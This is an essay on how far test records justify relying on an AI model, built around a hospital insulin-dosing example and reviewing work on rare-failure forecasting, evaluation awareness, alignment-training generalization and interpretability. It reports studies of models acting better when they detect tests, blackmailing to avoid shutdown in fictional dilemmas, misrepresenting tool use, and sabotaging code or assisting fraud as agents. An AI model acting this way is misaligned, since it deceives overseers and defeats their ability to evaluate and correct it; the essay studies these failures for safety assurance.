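A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 bad releases in 100,000 orders, roughly a year's worth for a hospital that writes 275 insulin orders a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the pharmacy would need three million clean orders. How low the rate has to be depends on how much harm a bad release does. A perfect record also means less than it seems to, since one failure among the 3,000 orders would have raised the limit only from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

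Many people would rather know how likely the next order is to go wrong. A Bayesian can answer that, but has to say first how likely different failure rates seemed before the test. Laplace's eighteenth-century formula, which he introduced for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean orders, the chance that the next one goes wrong is

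1/(n + 2)

or 1 in 3,002 for the hospital, about 0.033%. This is a third of the earlier limit because it averages over all the rates that remain plausible, while the limit is near the top of their range. Under the same prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 0.1%, so the two methods agree on the limit.

With this prior, the chance that the next m orders are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another 3,000 orders it is about one half, and for 100,000 it is about 3%. So someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees the hospital's record should still expect at least one bad release in the first year. That prior is pessimistic, since it gives the model even odds of failing its first order. The hospital may have good reasons to start with a more optimistic prior, such as years of experience with similar models. But then its confidence rests partly on those reasons,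 and the company should list them as part of its backing.

### Learning from near misses

So far each order has either passed or failed. But a language model usually picks its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it might hold the same order 999 times and release it once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. So a model that handled an order correctly once may not always do so. The limit of 3/n still holds, because it concerns the average chance of failure over orders and tries.

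*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses of this kind, which a pass mark ignores, to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test query, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so they keep the ten highest and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest of many values, suggests that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to log(−log Q(n)) against log n and extend it to larger n.

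Suppose the pharmacy reran every test order many times. The riskiest order in 100 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad release, and the riskiest in 1,000 had a 1 in 1,000 chance. These are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrank to three quarters of its size. According to the power law, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in orders, to −2.25 at 10,000 orders and about −1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest order in 100,000 would then have about a 2% chance of a bad release, far higher than any order in the test.

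Estimating such small chances directly takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original would respond harmfully. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within that range, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

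The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts were off by less than 0.02 on average in absolute terms. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, where its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

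### Later tests of the forecasts

In its plain-language summary, also called *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That works unless there is a warm spring at the bottom. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Even when the distributions match, the tests can miss a rare behavior that departs from the trend, as the spring does.

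Suppose one ward order in 5,000 is for a patient whose kidneys failed overnight. A random sample of 3,000 orders has a 55% chance of containing no such order, while 100,000 orders would contain about 20. If the model releases all 20, the limit of 0.1% is still correct, since they make up only 0.02% of orders. A forecast from near misses could be badly wrong, because the ordinary orders that produced the near misses don't involve the kidney problem.

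Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a rare kind of input can have this effect and that it biases the forecast downward. They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast (median over repeated draws).

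Those figures are the worst results for each model, and each forecast started from only 44 prompts. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts improved with larger test sets. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 5,000 prompts tended to be too high on some other measures, such as response length. Angell and colleagues report that better estimates for individual queries, combined with extreme value theory, can accurately predict a model's average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. They also found that harmless rewordings of a query could change its risk by orders of magnitude, so testing one wording gives little evidence about the others.

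The pharmacy could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which orders to examine more closely. For a number in a license, though, 3/n seems safer because it needs no assumption about how risk grows among the rarest orders. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest a third option, training the model until forecasts about it become accurate. In a game where models had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

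### From a benchmark score to a risk on the ward

In the hospital's real test, the pharmacy planted errors in some of the orders, so the orders were not a random sample. Suppose again that there were 150 orders with planted errors. Since the model released none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for such orders is 3/150, or 2%. If one ward order in 500 contains an error like the planted ones, the upper limit on releases of orders with such errors is 2% of 0.2%, or about 4 in 100,000 ward orders.

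The other 2,850 orders are the only evidence about dangers that nobody thought to plant. Even if they were a random sample of ward orders, and somebody would have noticed any harm, the upper limit on the rate of bad releases would be 3/2,850, or about 105 in 100,000. So almost all of the risk the test leaves open comes from errors the pharmacists didn't think of, such as the one involving the kidneys. Adding more misplaced decimal points to the test would hardly reduce that risk.

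Yu and colleagues apply the same multiplication to public benchmarks, the standard sets of prompts that developers use to compare models. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of responses that passed or failed. Some benchmarks also present that proportion as the probability of unsafe behavior, although the proportion depends on which prompts the designers chose.

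On one such benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused 83% of prompts about sexual content and 85% of prompts about violence and extremism. The scores are nearly the same, but sexual content was more than seven times as common in a large public collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how common the topic was. They estimate that the model would produce unwanted sexual content in about 1 in 100 queries and violent or extremist content in about 1 in 800.

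As an illustration, Yu and colleagues then use a benchmark score to estimate a yearly legal cost. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in response to 0.6% of a benchmark's attempts to trick it, and about 1% of real conversations contain tricks of that kind. Around 2 in 1,000 complaints of infringement lead to a lawsuit. For a service with 1,000 users a day who each ask ten questions, and a typical court award of about $32,000, the expected loss is roughly $10,000 a year. This estimate depends heavily on figures from outside the benchmark. If the lawsuit rate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the total. Awards also ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions, so the average award, which an expected loss requires, is probably well above the typical one.

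The advice to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment doesn't fit every test. When designers fill a benchmark with hard cases, its failure rate can be far above the rate in ordinary use, as in the copyright example. Adding a safety margin makes more sense after correcting the failure rate for how common those cases are in ordinary use.

Developers with enough real data can avoid the correction by testing on what users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last response with one from a newer model. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new responses to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with the observed rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, and the median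 error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real working environment closely enough. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half.

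The simulation also made the test harder to recognize. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled nearly all traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would have had much less evidence that it was being tested. But the method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

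The hospital could do something similar by running the model silently for a few months. The model would record a decision on every real order, while pharmacists continued to decide what reached the patients.

### The license that the record backs

If the pharmacy has met the three assumptions, the company can issue a license like this: "Nurses and pharmacists at this hospital may let this version of the model release or hold insulin orders of the kind we tested, under the current dosing rules. We expect fewer than 1 bad release in 1,000 orders, with 95% confidence."

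This license covers only the rate of bad releases, so it doesn't entitle a nurse to conclude that tonight's dose is safe. It is also only partly about alignment, because the pharmacy counted every bad release, whether the cause was a bad goal or a misread chart. The rate of failures caused by bad goals must still be below the same limit, which gives the company some warrant for telling nurses that they needn't take special precautions against the model's goals on the ward. But the company has no warrant for saying that the model wants patients to be safe, because a model that wanted signatures could have earned the same license.

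A clean test record for one version of a model doesn't support reliance on a new version unless somebody can show that the old results carry over. Keeping the same version isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Reliance on a test record should therefore be limited to a set period as well as to the version tested.

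The hospital can renew the license with evidence from the ward. After 100,000 clean orders, the limit on the rate of bad releases would be 0.003%, but only if people were still checking well enough to notice one, and the license gives nurses a reason to stop recalculating doses. To keep collecting evidence, the pharmacy could choose ten releases at random every day and have a pharmacist read the whole chart for each, including the lab results. A year of clean checks would cover 3,650 orders, enough on their own to support a limit of about 0.08%.

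## Does a clean record support reliance on cases unlike any tested?

Suppose the ward license has worked. The model has handled 100,000 insulin orders without a bad release, and the pharmacy has checked charts carefully enough to have noticed one. Then the supplier fails. The director proposes letting the model rewrite the dosing rules because no one on staff has a comparable record.

The 3/n limit doesn't help the director, because it applies only to further orders from the population the model already handles, and a dosing rule isn't one of those. The new job also requires the model to choose between patients, which it never had to do on the ward, where there was enough insulin for everyone. "Release what is safe for the patient" therefore fits every ward order but doesn't settle who gets the last vials. Even if we were sure that the model aims at patient safety on the ward, we might not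 know what it would aim at in the shortage.

### Past accuracy on its own

The director is relying only on how often a process has been right, which the philosopher Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls "brute inductive considerations". Duede thinks scientists can be entitled to rely on deep learning, the technique behind language models, but he denies that a track record alone can entitle them.

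The record of deep learning in general can't justify relying on the model in untested cases, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good network. The record of one particular network is weak evidence too, because training can produce many networks that score equally well on test data and then behave very differently in use. Say the company trained the pharmacy's model five times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and all five versions passed the 3,000 orders. Asked for a shortage rule, one version might space the extra doses six hours apart and another four. The hospital can't tell from the clean record which kind it bought, because all five have the same record.

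If the company still has the other versions, it can easily check this by asking all five for a draft. Where the drafts disagree, the record wasn't enough to determine the answer. Agreement would show much less, since the five share nearly all of their training.

Duede also worries about rare cases. In many domains the data have fat tails, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than they would under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, about one value in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the middle. The Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples, has no standard deviation, so we measure distance in units of its own width instead. About one value in eight lies more than five units from the middle, and about one in 157 lies more than a hundred units out. A test drawn from such a domain can include many extreme cases and still be a poor guide to how extreme the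 next one will be. Drug shortages may well be like this. Most might last a week and affect one product, but one might last for months, and the substitutes might run out too.

The opacity of large networks makes both problems worse. Scientists can usually look at how an ordinary model represents its subject and reject it if it gets the right answers for a bad reason. Nobody can yet read a large network's parameters in that way, so we can't reject the bad networks among equally accurate ones, or see where a good one will stop working.

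This argument leaves the ward license largely intact, because that license only limits the *proportion* of bad releases, which a random sample can do however strange the rare orders are. Fat tails could ruin an estimate of the average harm, because one release might do more damage than a thousand others. But the hospital has no sample from the shortage, so Duede's conclusion is hard to avoid there.

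### The fact that would join the two jobs

If the record isn't enough, we also need a fact about the subject matter, as Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all of them do, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point. The same form of inference fails for samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton concludes that no pattern of inductive inference works everywhere. Each works only where the facts behind it hold, and we control the risk of error by checking those facts.

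*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of Norton's later book on the theory, covers cases where no such fact is available. Suppose we join a claim from astronomy and an unrelated claim from economics into a single hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts the astronomical claim, which astronomers find to be true. This gives the economic claim no support, because nothing connects the two. The director's hypothesis also joins two claims, that the model handles ward orders well *and* that it will write good shortage rules. It predicts the clean record, but the record supports the claim about rules only if some fact connects handling orders well to writing good rules.

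We know facts of this kind about people. When a hospital moves a careful ward pharmacist onto the committee that writes the rules, it draws on long experience of pharmacists, who went through similar training and would nearly all be horrified to have killed a patient. To rely on the model in the same way, the hospital would need to know that a single goal governs both kinds of work, rather than a separate habit for each, that the model understands how the substitute insulins act, and that it behaves in use as it does in tests. Somebody could investigate each of these, though the evidence would rest on further inductions, which depend on further facts. Norton accepts this, and thinks that justifying induction comes down to the ordinary work of justifying facts.

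The theory also weakens the earlier argument from Dennett's measure of patterns. That measure gave the hospital a reason to prefer "releases what is safe" to "releases what is safe whenever an order looks like a test", because the first description is shorter. Norton holds that simplicity only stands in for background facts. On his view, the shorter description is a better guide to new cases only if training tends to produce models that follow short descriptions. And a description that is short in English may not be short in a network's settings.

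### What a finite test can identify

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a theorem about the gap between a record and new cases. An interaction history is a sequence of the model's inputs and its responses. A test regime, written E, can produce only a finite set of these histories. For the pharmacy, the histories consist of the 3,000 charts and the possible answers to them.

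An alignment hypothesis, written θ, specifies how the model would behave in *every* possible history, including those that nobody has tested. It might do this through a goal, a ranking of outcomes or a list of rules, and the theorem works the same way for all of them. Each hypothesis assigns a probability

π_θ(a | h, z)

to each action a, given the history h and a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that tends to differ between tests and use, such as unusually complete charts. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal like this, whether or not it has any notion of being tested. A model that learned to read tidy charts and gets lost in messy ones counts. So does a model that behaves well on purpose when somebody is watching. During the test, nobody could tell them apart by their behavior.

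Two hypotheses are equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. All the hypotheses equivalent to the true one make up its indistinguishability set. The theorem then assumes that:

1. The testers see the model's behavior only in a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which behavior depends on the signal.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree about every history in the test, for every signal that can occur there, and disagree about some history outside it.

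So no test in that regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a history is the product of one factor for each thing the testers show the model and one factor for each action it takes, averaged over the possible signals. The testers' factors don't depend on the hypothesis, and the model's factors are equal because the two hypotheses agree throughout the test. Every set of results is therefore equally probable under both, and any rule for picking the true hypothesis from the results does no better than guessing.

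Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion a practical form. The equal probabilities cancel, which leaves

P(θ | results) / P(θ′ | results) = P(θ) / P(θ′)

If the hospital thought the safety goal and the signature goal equally likely before the test, it should still think so after 3,000 orders, or three million, on which both goals lead to the same behavior. Any reason to favor one goal has to come from something other than those orders.

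The proof's conclusion nearly follows from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist, and the proof doesn't need evaluation awareness. "Wants the patient safe" and "wants a signature" predict the same behavior on all of the pharmacy's orders, even if nothing signals a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it defeats the usual remedy of adding test cases. The pharmacy can separate those two goals by adding the order for the patient with failing kidneys. But a model that behaves well whenever charts look like test charts will hold that order too, and will behave well on every order the pharmacy adds afterward, unless the additions stop looking like a test.

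Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 9 times and the shortcut agent failed 8 times. Santos-Grueiro then removed the guardrails from half of the layouts and left the lava as it was. In another 100,000 runs each, the careful agent failed 24 times and the shortcut agent failed 48,381 times. The low failure rate in the original test was accurate, but only for bridges with guardrails.

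Santos-Grueiro also shows that an agent can't treat use and testing differently if it can't tell them apart. Let V be the largest gap between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use, and let I be the amount of information that the signals carry about which of the two the agent is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the signals carry no information about whether the model is being tested, the gap is zero. If that information, I, is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, as OpenAI did when it replayed real conversations that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell from live ones. But when the signals give the situation away completely, I is about 0.69 and the formula's limit is above 1, so it doesn't rule out any gap. A model tested only on ward orders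 can easily tell that rewriting the rules is a different task.

To show that such policies can exist in a real language model, Santos-Grueiro deliberately produced one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The model gave one harmless label when its instructions marked the setting as a test and another when they marked it as ordinary use, and it made no errors on new prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of cases it gave neither label, and in all but one of the others it gave the test label, whichever setting the wording described. The experiment shows that a model can behave perfectly in a marked test and follow a different policy elsewhere. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, and this one relied so heavily on exact wording that a few paraphrases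 exposed it.

### What the tests still establish

The theorem is about identifying one hypothesis from behavior alone. Tests can still bound a model's behavior under the conditions they cover, as the 3/n limit does for ward orders, and Santos-Grueiro presents them as tools for this. Tests also find failures, and one failure can be more informative than any number of successes. If the model knows what the lab result means and still releases the dose for the patient with failing kidneys, the hospital can reject "wants the patient safe" as an exact description of the model.

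### Why would the description go on working?

The stance-relative reading faces this problem directly, since it makes alignment a matter of how well a description predicts. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post by jbkjr that explains Dennett's view and recommends it to AI safety researchers. Arguments about AI risk predict that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the intentional strategy predicts the system's behavior, then the strategy has succeeded only in the circumstances we have observed, none of which involved a disaster. Shah asked why anyone should expect it to keep working in circumstances that do. He thought an argument about risk needs something more, such as details of the mechanism, trends that researchers can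 extrapolate, or an analysis of what kinds of system training favors.

Shah was objecting to arguments for alarm, but his objection applies equally to arguments for reassurance. Someone who argues that "the model wants patients to be safe, so its shortage rules will be safe" is also inferring a new kind of behavior from observed behavior.

jbkjr replied that the strategy need not be limited to situations already observed, because we can require the description to predict new cases too. To find such a description, we would want it to match the causes of the behavior as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. According to jbkjr, those assumptions explain why a description carries over to new cases, and the intentional stance still explains what people mean by "agent". Shah agreed with all of this.

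The definition of "aligned" over a domain already includes jbkjr's requirement, since the company can name a domain that covers the shortage. Such descriptions do sometimes hold for new kinds of case, as when Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers to kinds of question they hadn't used to infer its belief. But the definition only states what would make the claim true, and the director needs a reason to think it is true.

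### Three colleagues answer the director

The hospital's lawyer thinks the tests justify relying on the model only in the kinds of cases they covered. Nobody tested the model on rules, so the lawyer sees no warrant for relying on its rules. Duede's argument and the theorem support this position, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Its weakness is that the tests alone don't settle which new cases are similar enough to the tested ones. Tomorrow's ward order is also new, since it concerns a patient the model has never seen, but the lawyer allows it because a patient's name makes no difference to the dose. That judgment relies on facts about insulin and the model, and Norton said every induction relies on facts in this way.

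Further testing can also move the boundary between tested and untested cases. The hospital could collect the records of 30 past shortages, have the model draft rules for each, and ask pharmacists to compare the drafts with what happened to the patients. If none of the drafts was dangerous, the 3/n formula would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous drafts at about 10%. This limit would at least apply to the job in question, drafting shortage rules, but it is weak. It also assumes that the next shortage resembles the old ones and that the model can't tell a replay from a live request.

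The head pharmacist would rely on the model in cases unlike those tested if it had already done well at work that was new to it. Suppose the hospital moved it from insulin to blood thinners, then to the children's ward, discharge prescriptions and finally night cover. Each time, before anyone had adjusted the model, the description "wants the patient safe" correctly predicted what it would do. People often earn trust this way, and the idea suits Peirce, for whom a true belief is one that holds up as inquiry continues.

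The evidence here is the number of moves, though, not the number of orders. Under Laplace's formula, after four clean moves the chance that the next one goes wrong is 1 in 6, however many thousands of orders the model handled after each. The moves also have to be able to show which of the rival goals the model has. If a pharmacist countersigned everything in all four jobs, the clean record also fits a model that wants a signature. A single job in which the model had to tell the pharmacists that they were wrong would be better evidence than all four.

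An engineer at the meeting accepts only facts about what produces the model's behavior as grounds for relying on it in untested cases. Engineers can know that a bridge will hold a truck heavier than any that has crossed it because they understand the steel. Likewise, this engineer wants to know what the company rewarded in training and what happens inside the model when it weighs one patient's need against another's. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding. Nobody understands a large network as well as engineers understand steel, but nobody understands pharmacists' brains that well either, and hospitals reasonably trust pharmacists with new problems.

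The engineer is still right that inferring how the model will act in the shortage requires some fact about what produces its behavior. The pharmacist's new cases are one way to find such a fact. If "wants the patient safe" keeps predicting what the model does in jobs where the rival goals would have led it to act differently, a single stable tendency probably produces its behavior in all of them. That conclusion could still be wrong if the model noticed each time that it was being tested. This hospital has neither the engineer's kind of evidence nor the pharmacist's, only the ward record, so it should follow the lawyer.

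### How far alignment training carries over

The company might know more than the hospital, because it trained the model. Some developers have measured whether alignment training changes a model's behavior in situations unlike those in its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The main tests placed the model in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before the new training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

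Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced dilemmas much like those in the tests and resisted the temptation each time. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its decision in terms of its values, and to about 1% with a larger set of such transcripts.

The researchers got the same improvement with a training set that looked quite different and was about one twenty-eighth the size. In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant only gave advice and used no tools. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate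 was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on near copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on audits the researchers had kept separate. So two models can do almost equally well on one test and differ elsewhere, as Duede warned, and knowing how their developers trained them helps predict which will do better. If the company prepared its model for the pharmacy by training it on thousands of similar orders, the clean record is poor support for relying on it during the shortage. The same record would be better support if the company had taught the model to explain, in many settings, why one treatment is safer than another.

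Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a similar history. Anthropic trained it on near copies of the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on the copies. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests had another explanation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recounts that the model had recognized when it was being tested and behaved much better then.

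These experiments partly support the engineer's case, but they don't establish it for a drug shortage. Going from giving advice in a chat to acting alone with tools is a real change, but both situations were recognizably ethical dilemmas. Choosing a four-hour interval for a dosing rule looks like arithmetic, so a model might never apply its ethical training to it. Kutasov and colleagues also experimented mostly on small and mid-sized models, don't fully understand why their methods work, and caution that other companies may get different results.

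OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a different result with a related method. Researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the later stages of training, and any effects tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Aligned documents led to about the same scores as misaligned ones on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. OpenAI calls its findings early, and it used different documents and a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do suggest that "training of this kind carries over" may hold for some models and documents but not others, which makes it more like the claim about wax than the claim about bismuth.

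In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about first. A company that knows only the last stage of its model's training may therefore not know how the model will apply that training to new cases.

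Overall, the outlook is less encouraging than the best experiments suggest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as agents. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

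Lindsey's statement and the findings of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible, since Lindsey describes what often happens and the experiments show that some methods do much better than others. For a hospital that knows only that the company did some alignment training, Lindsey's statement is the better guide. The company could change that by showing that the training it gave this version of the model carried over to tests it had kept out of training. Those tests would have to differ from the training about as much as a shortage differs from the ward.

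### What medicine does without a mechanism

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. They are justified in doing so by the process of developing and testing the drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, propose a similar basis for relying on machine learning systems. They build on an account of drug development by the bioethicists Jonathan Kimmelman and Alex John London, in which a molecule is not a treatment by itself. Researchers also have to find the dose, timing, patients and accompanying treatments that make it useful, and the limits of its usefulness. Drug development produces this package of information, called an intervention ensemble.

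According to Ratti and Zuchowski, a good package supports reliance by giving reasons to believe that the drug works under the conditions of its development, which they call ensemble-reliability. It also lets a doctor compare those conditions with a new patient's and judge whether the drug will work for that patient, which they call use-reliability. The corresponding package for an AI system would record the data and equipment behind it, its intended users, how the developers measured its performance and why they chose that measure, how well it performs for important subgroups, and what decisions it is meant to support.

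The package often supports reliance by ruling out known failures. One of their examples is a system, described in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ratings matched the data, because hospitals treated those patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed urgent care would have sent home the people who most needed it. A record of where the data came from would have exposed the problem.

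The pharmacy's clean record has the same weakness. The model achieved it under the present dosing rules, with pharmacists reviewing the orders it held and nurses measuring patients' blood sugar. Some of the ward's safety comes from rules that the model would now be changing. Ratti and Zuchowski add that there is no reason to assume a system developed to *inform* treatment decisions can reliably *drive* them, and writing the rules is much closer to driving. On their account, the development process doesn't justify relying on the model during the shortage. The director can still use it to see which conditions have changed and therefore what the hospital would have to test.

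The comparison with medicine fails in one respect, because a model, unlike a molecule, might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Patients' expectations can also affect a drug trial, but researchers can handle that by giving some patients a placebo. Good records of the training data and test scores wouldn't reveal whether a model had recognized its tests, so the package for a language model also needs evidence about evaluation awareness.

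### Looking inside as backing for the license

Some of that evidence can come from inside the model, where the theorem's limits don't apply, because two models that behave identically in every test may still differ in their internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the model's training data.

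Developers may need such tools more as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who reads only the written reasoning will miss more of what led to a decision.

For the shortage, the company could ask the model to draft rules for a simulated shortage and inspect its internal activity as it does so. If the readings contained repeated references to the patients' kidneys and none to the pharmacist's approval, that would count in favor of the safety goal. If they included text about the shortage seeming to be an exercise, the company would know to give a good draft little weight. But someone also has to show that text about "protecting the patient" corresponds to something that controls what the model does. Santos-Grueiro notes that tying internal features to robust alignment,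 rather than to a habit that works only in tests, remains an open problem. We usually check by changing the internal activity and watching the behavior, which again covers only the cases tried.

Someone who takes the inner-fact reading will treat such findings as evidence of the inner fact that "aligned" describes. On the license reading, they are part of the backing for the license, along with the 100,000 orders and the replays of past shortages. They can entitle the company to extend the license to the dosing rules, but whether the license is a good one depends on what the model would do with those rules. Suppose the company extended the license because the findings looked excellent, and the model then kept the four-hour interval because the pharmacists would sign it. The company could point to the findings to explain why it had issued the license, but it would still have to withdraw the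 license.

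## How sure must we be before relying on a model when a mistake would be grave?

The lawyer, the head pharmacist and the engineer disagreed about what kind of evidence would justify letting the model write the shortage rules. The hospital also has to decide how much evidence is enough. It might let the same model sort the catering orders after a week's trial, yet want years of results before trusting it with insulin. A week without mistakes is equally good evidence in both cases, but a mistake with insulin could do far more harm.

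### Rudner's argument

Philosophers had long pointed out that scientists' values affect which problems they choose, and that scientists have prejudices like anybody else. Their opponents answered that the choice of problems comes before the science starts, and that prejudice is a fault to correct. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, tried to show that ethical judgment enters scientific reasoning itself:

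1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to be wrong.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make ethical judgments.

We would want to be very sure before accepting the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we would settle for much less if the hypothesis were that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists needed that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

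The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas recounts in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel listed four outcomes: accepting a truth, rejecting a falsehood, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth. He thought we must assign a value to each outcome before we can say what makes a good rule for accepting hypotheses. But he also held that values don't support a hypothesis. The hospital's fear of overdoses is a reason to ask for more evidence that the model is safe, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

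Only some values are relevant to how much evidence we need. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, counts the harm of believing a claim if it is false, but not how pleasant it would be if the claim were true. If the director hopes the model is aligned because next year's budget assumes it, that hope is no reason to accept weaker evidence.

### Working out the threshold

Let B be the benefit when relying on the model goes well, L the loss when it goes badly, and p the chance that it goes badly. Both amounts are measured against not relying on the model. On average, relying on it gains

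(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive only if

p < B/(B + L)

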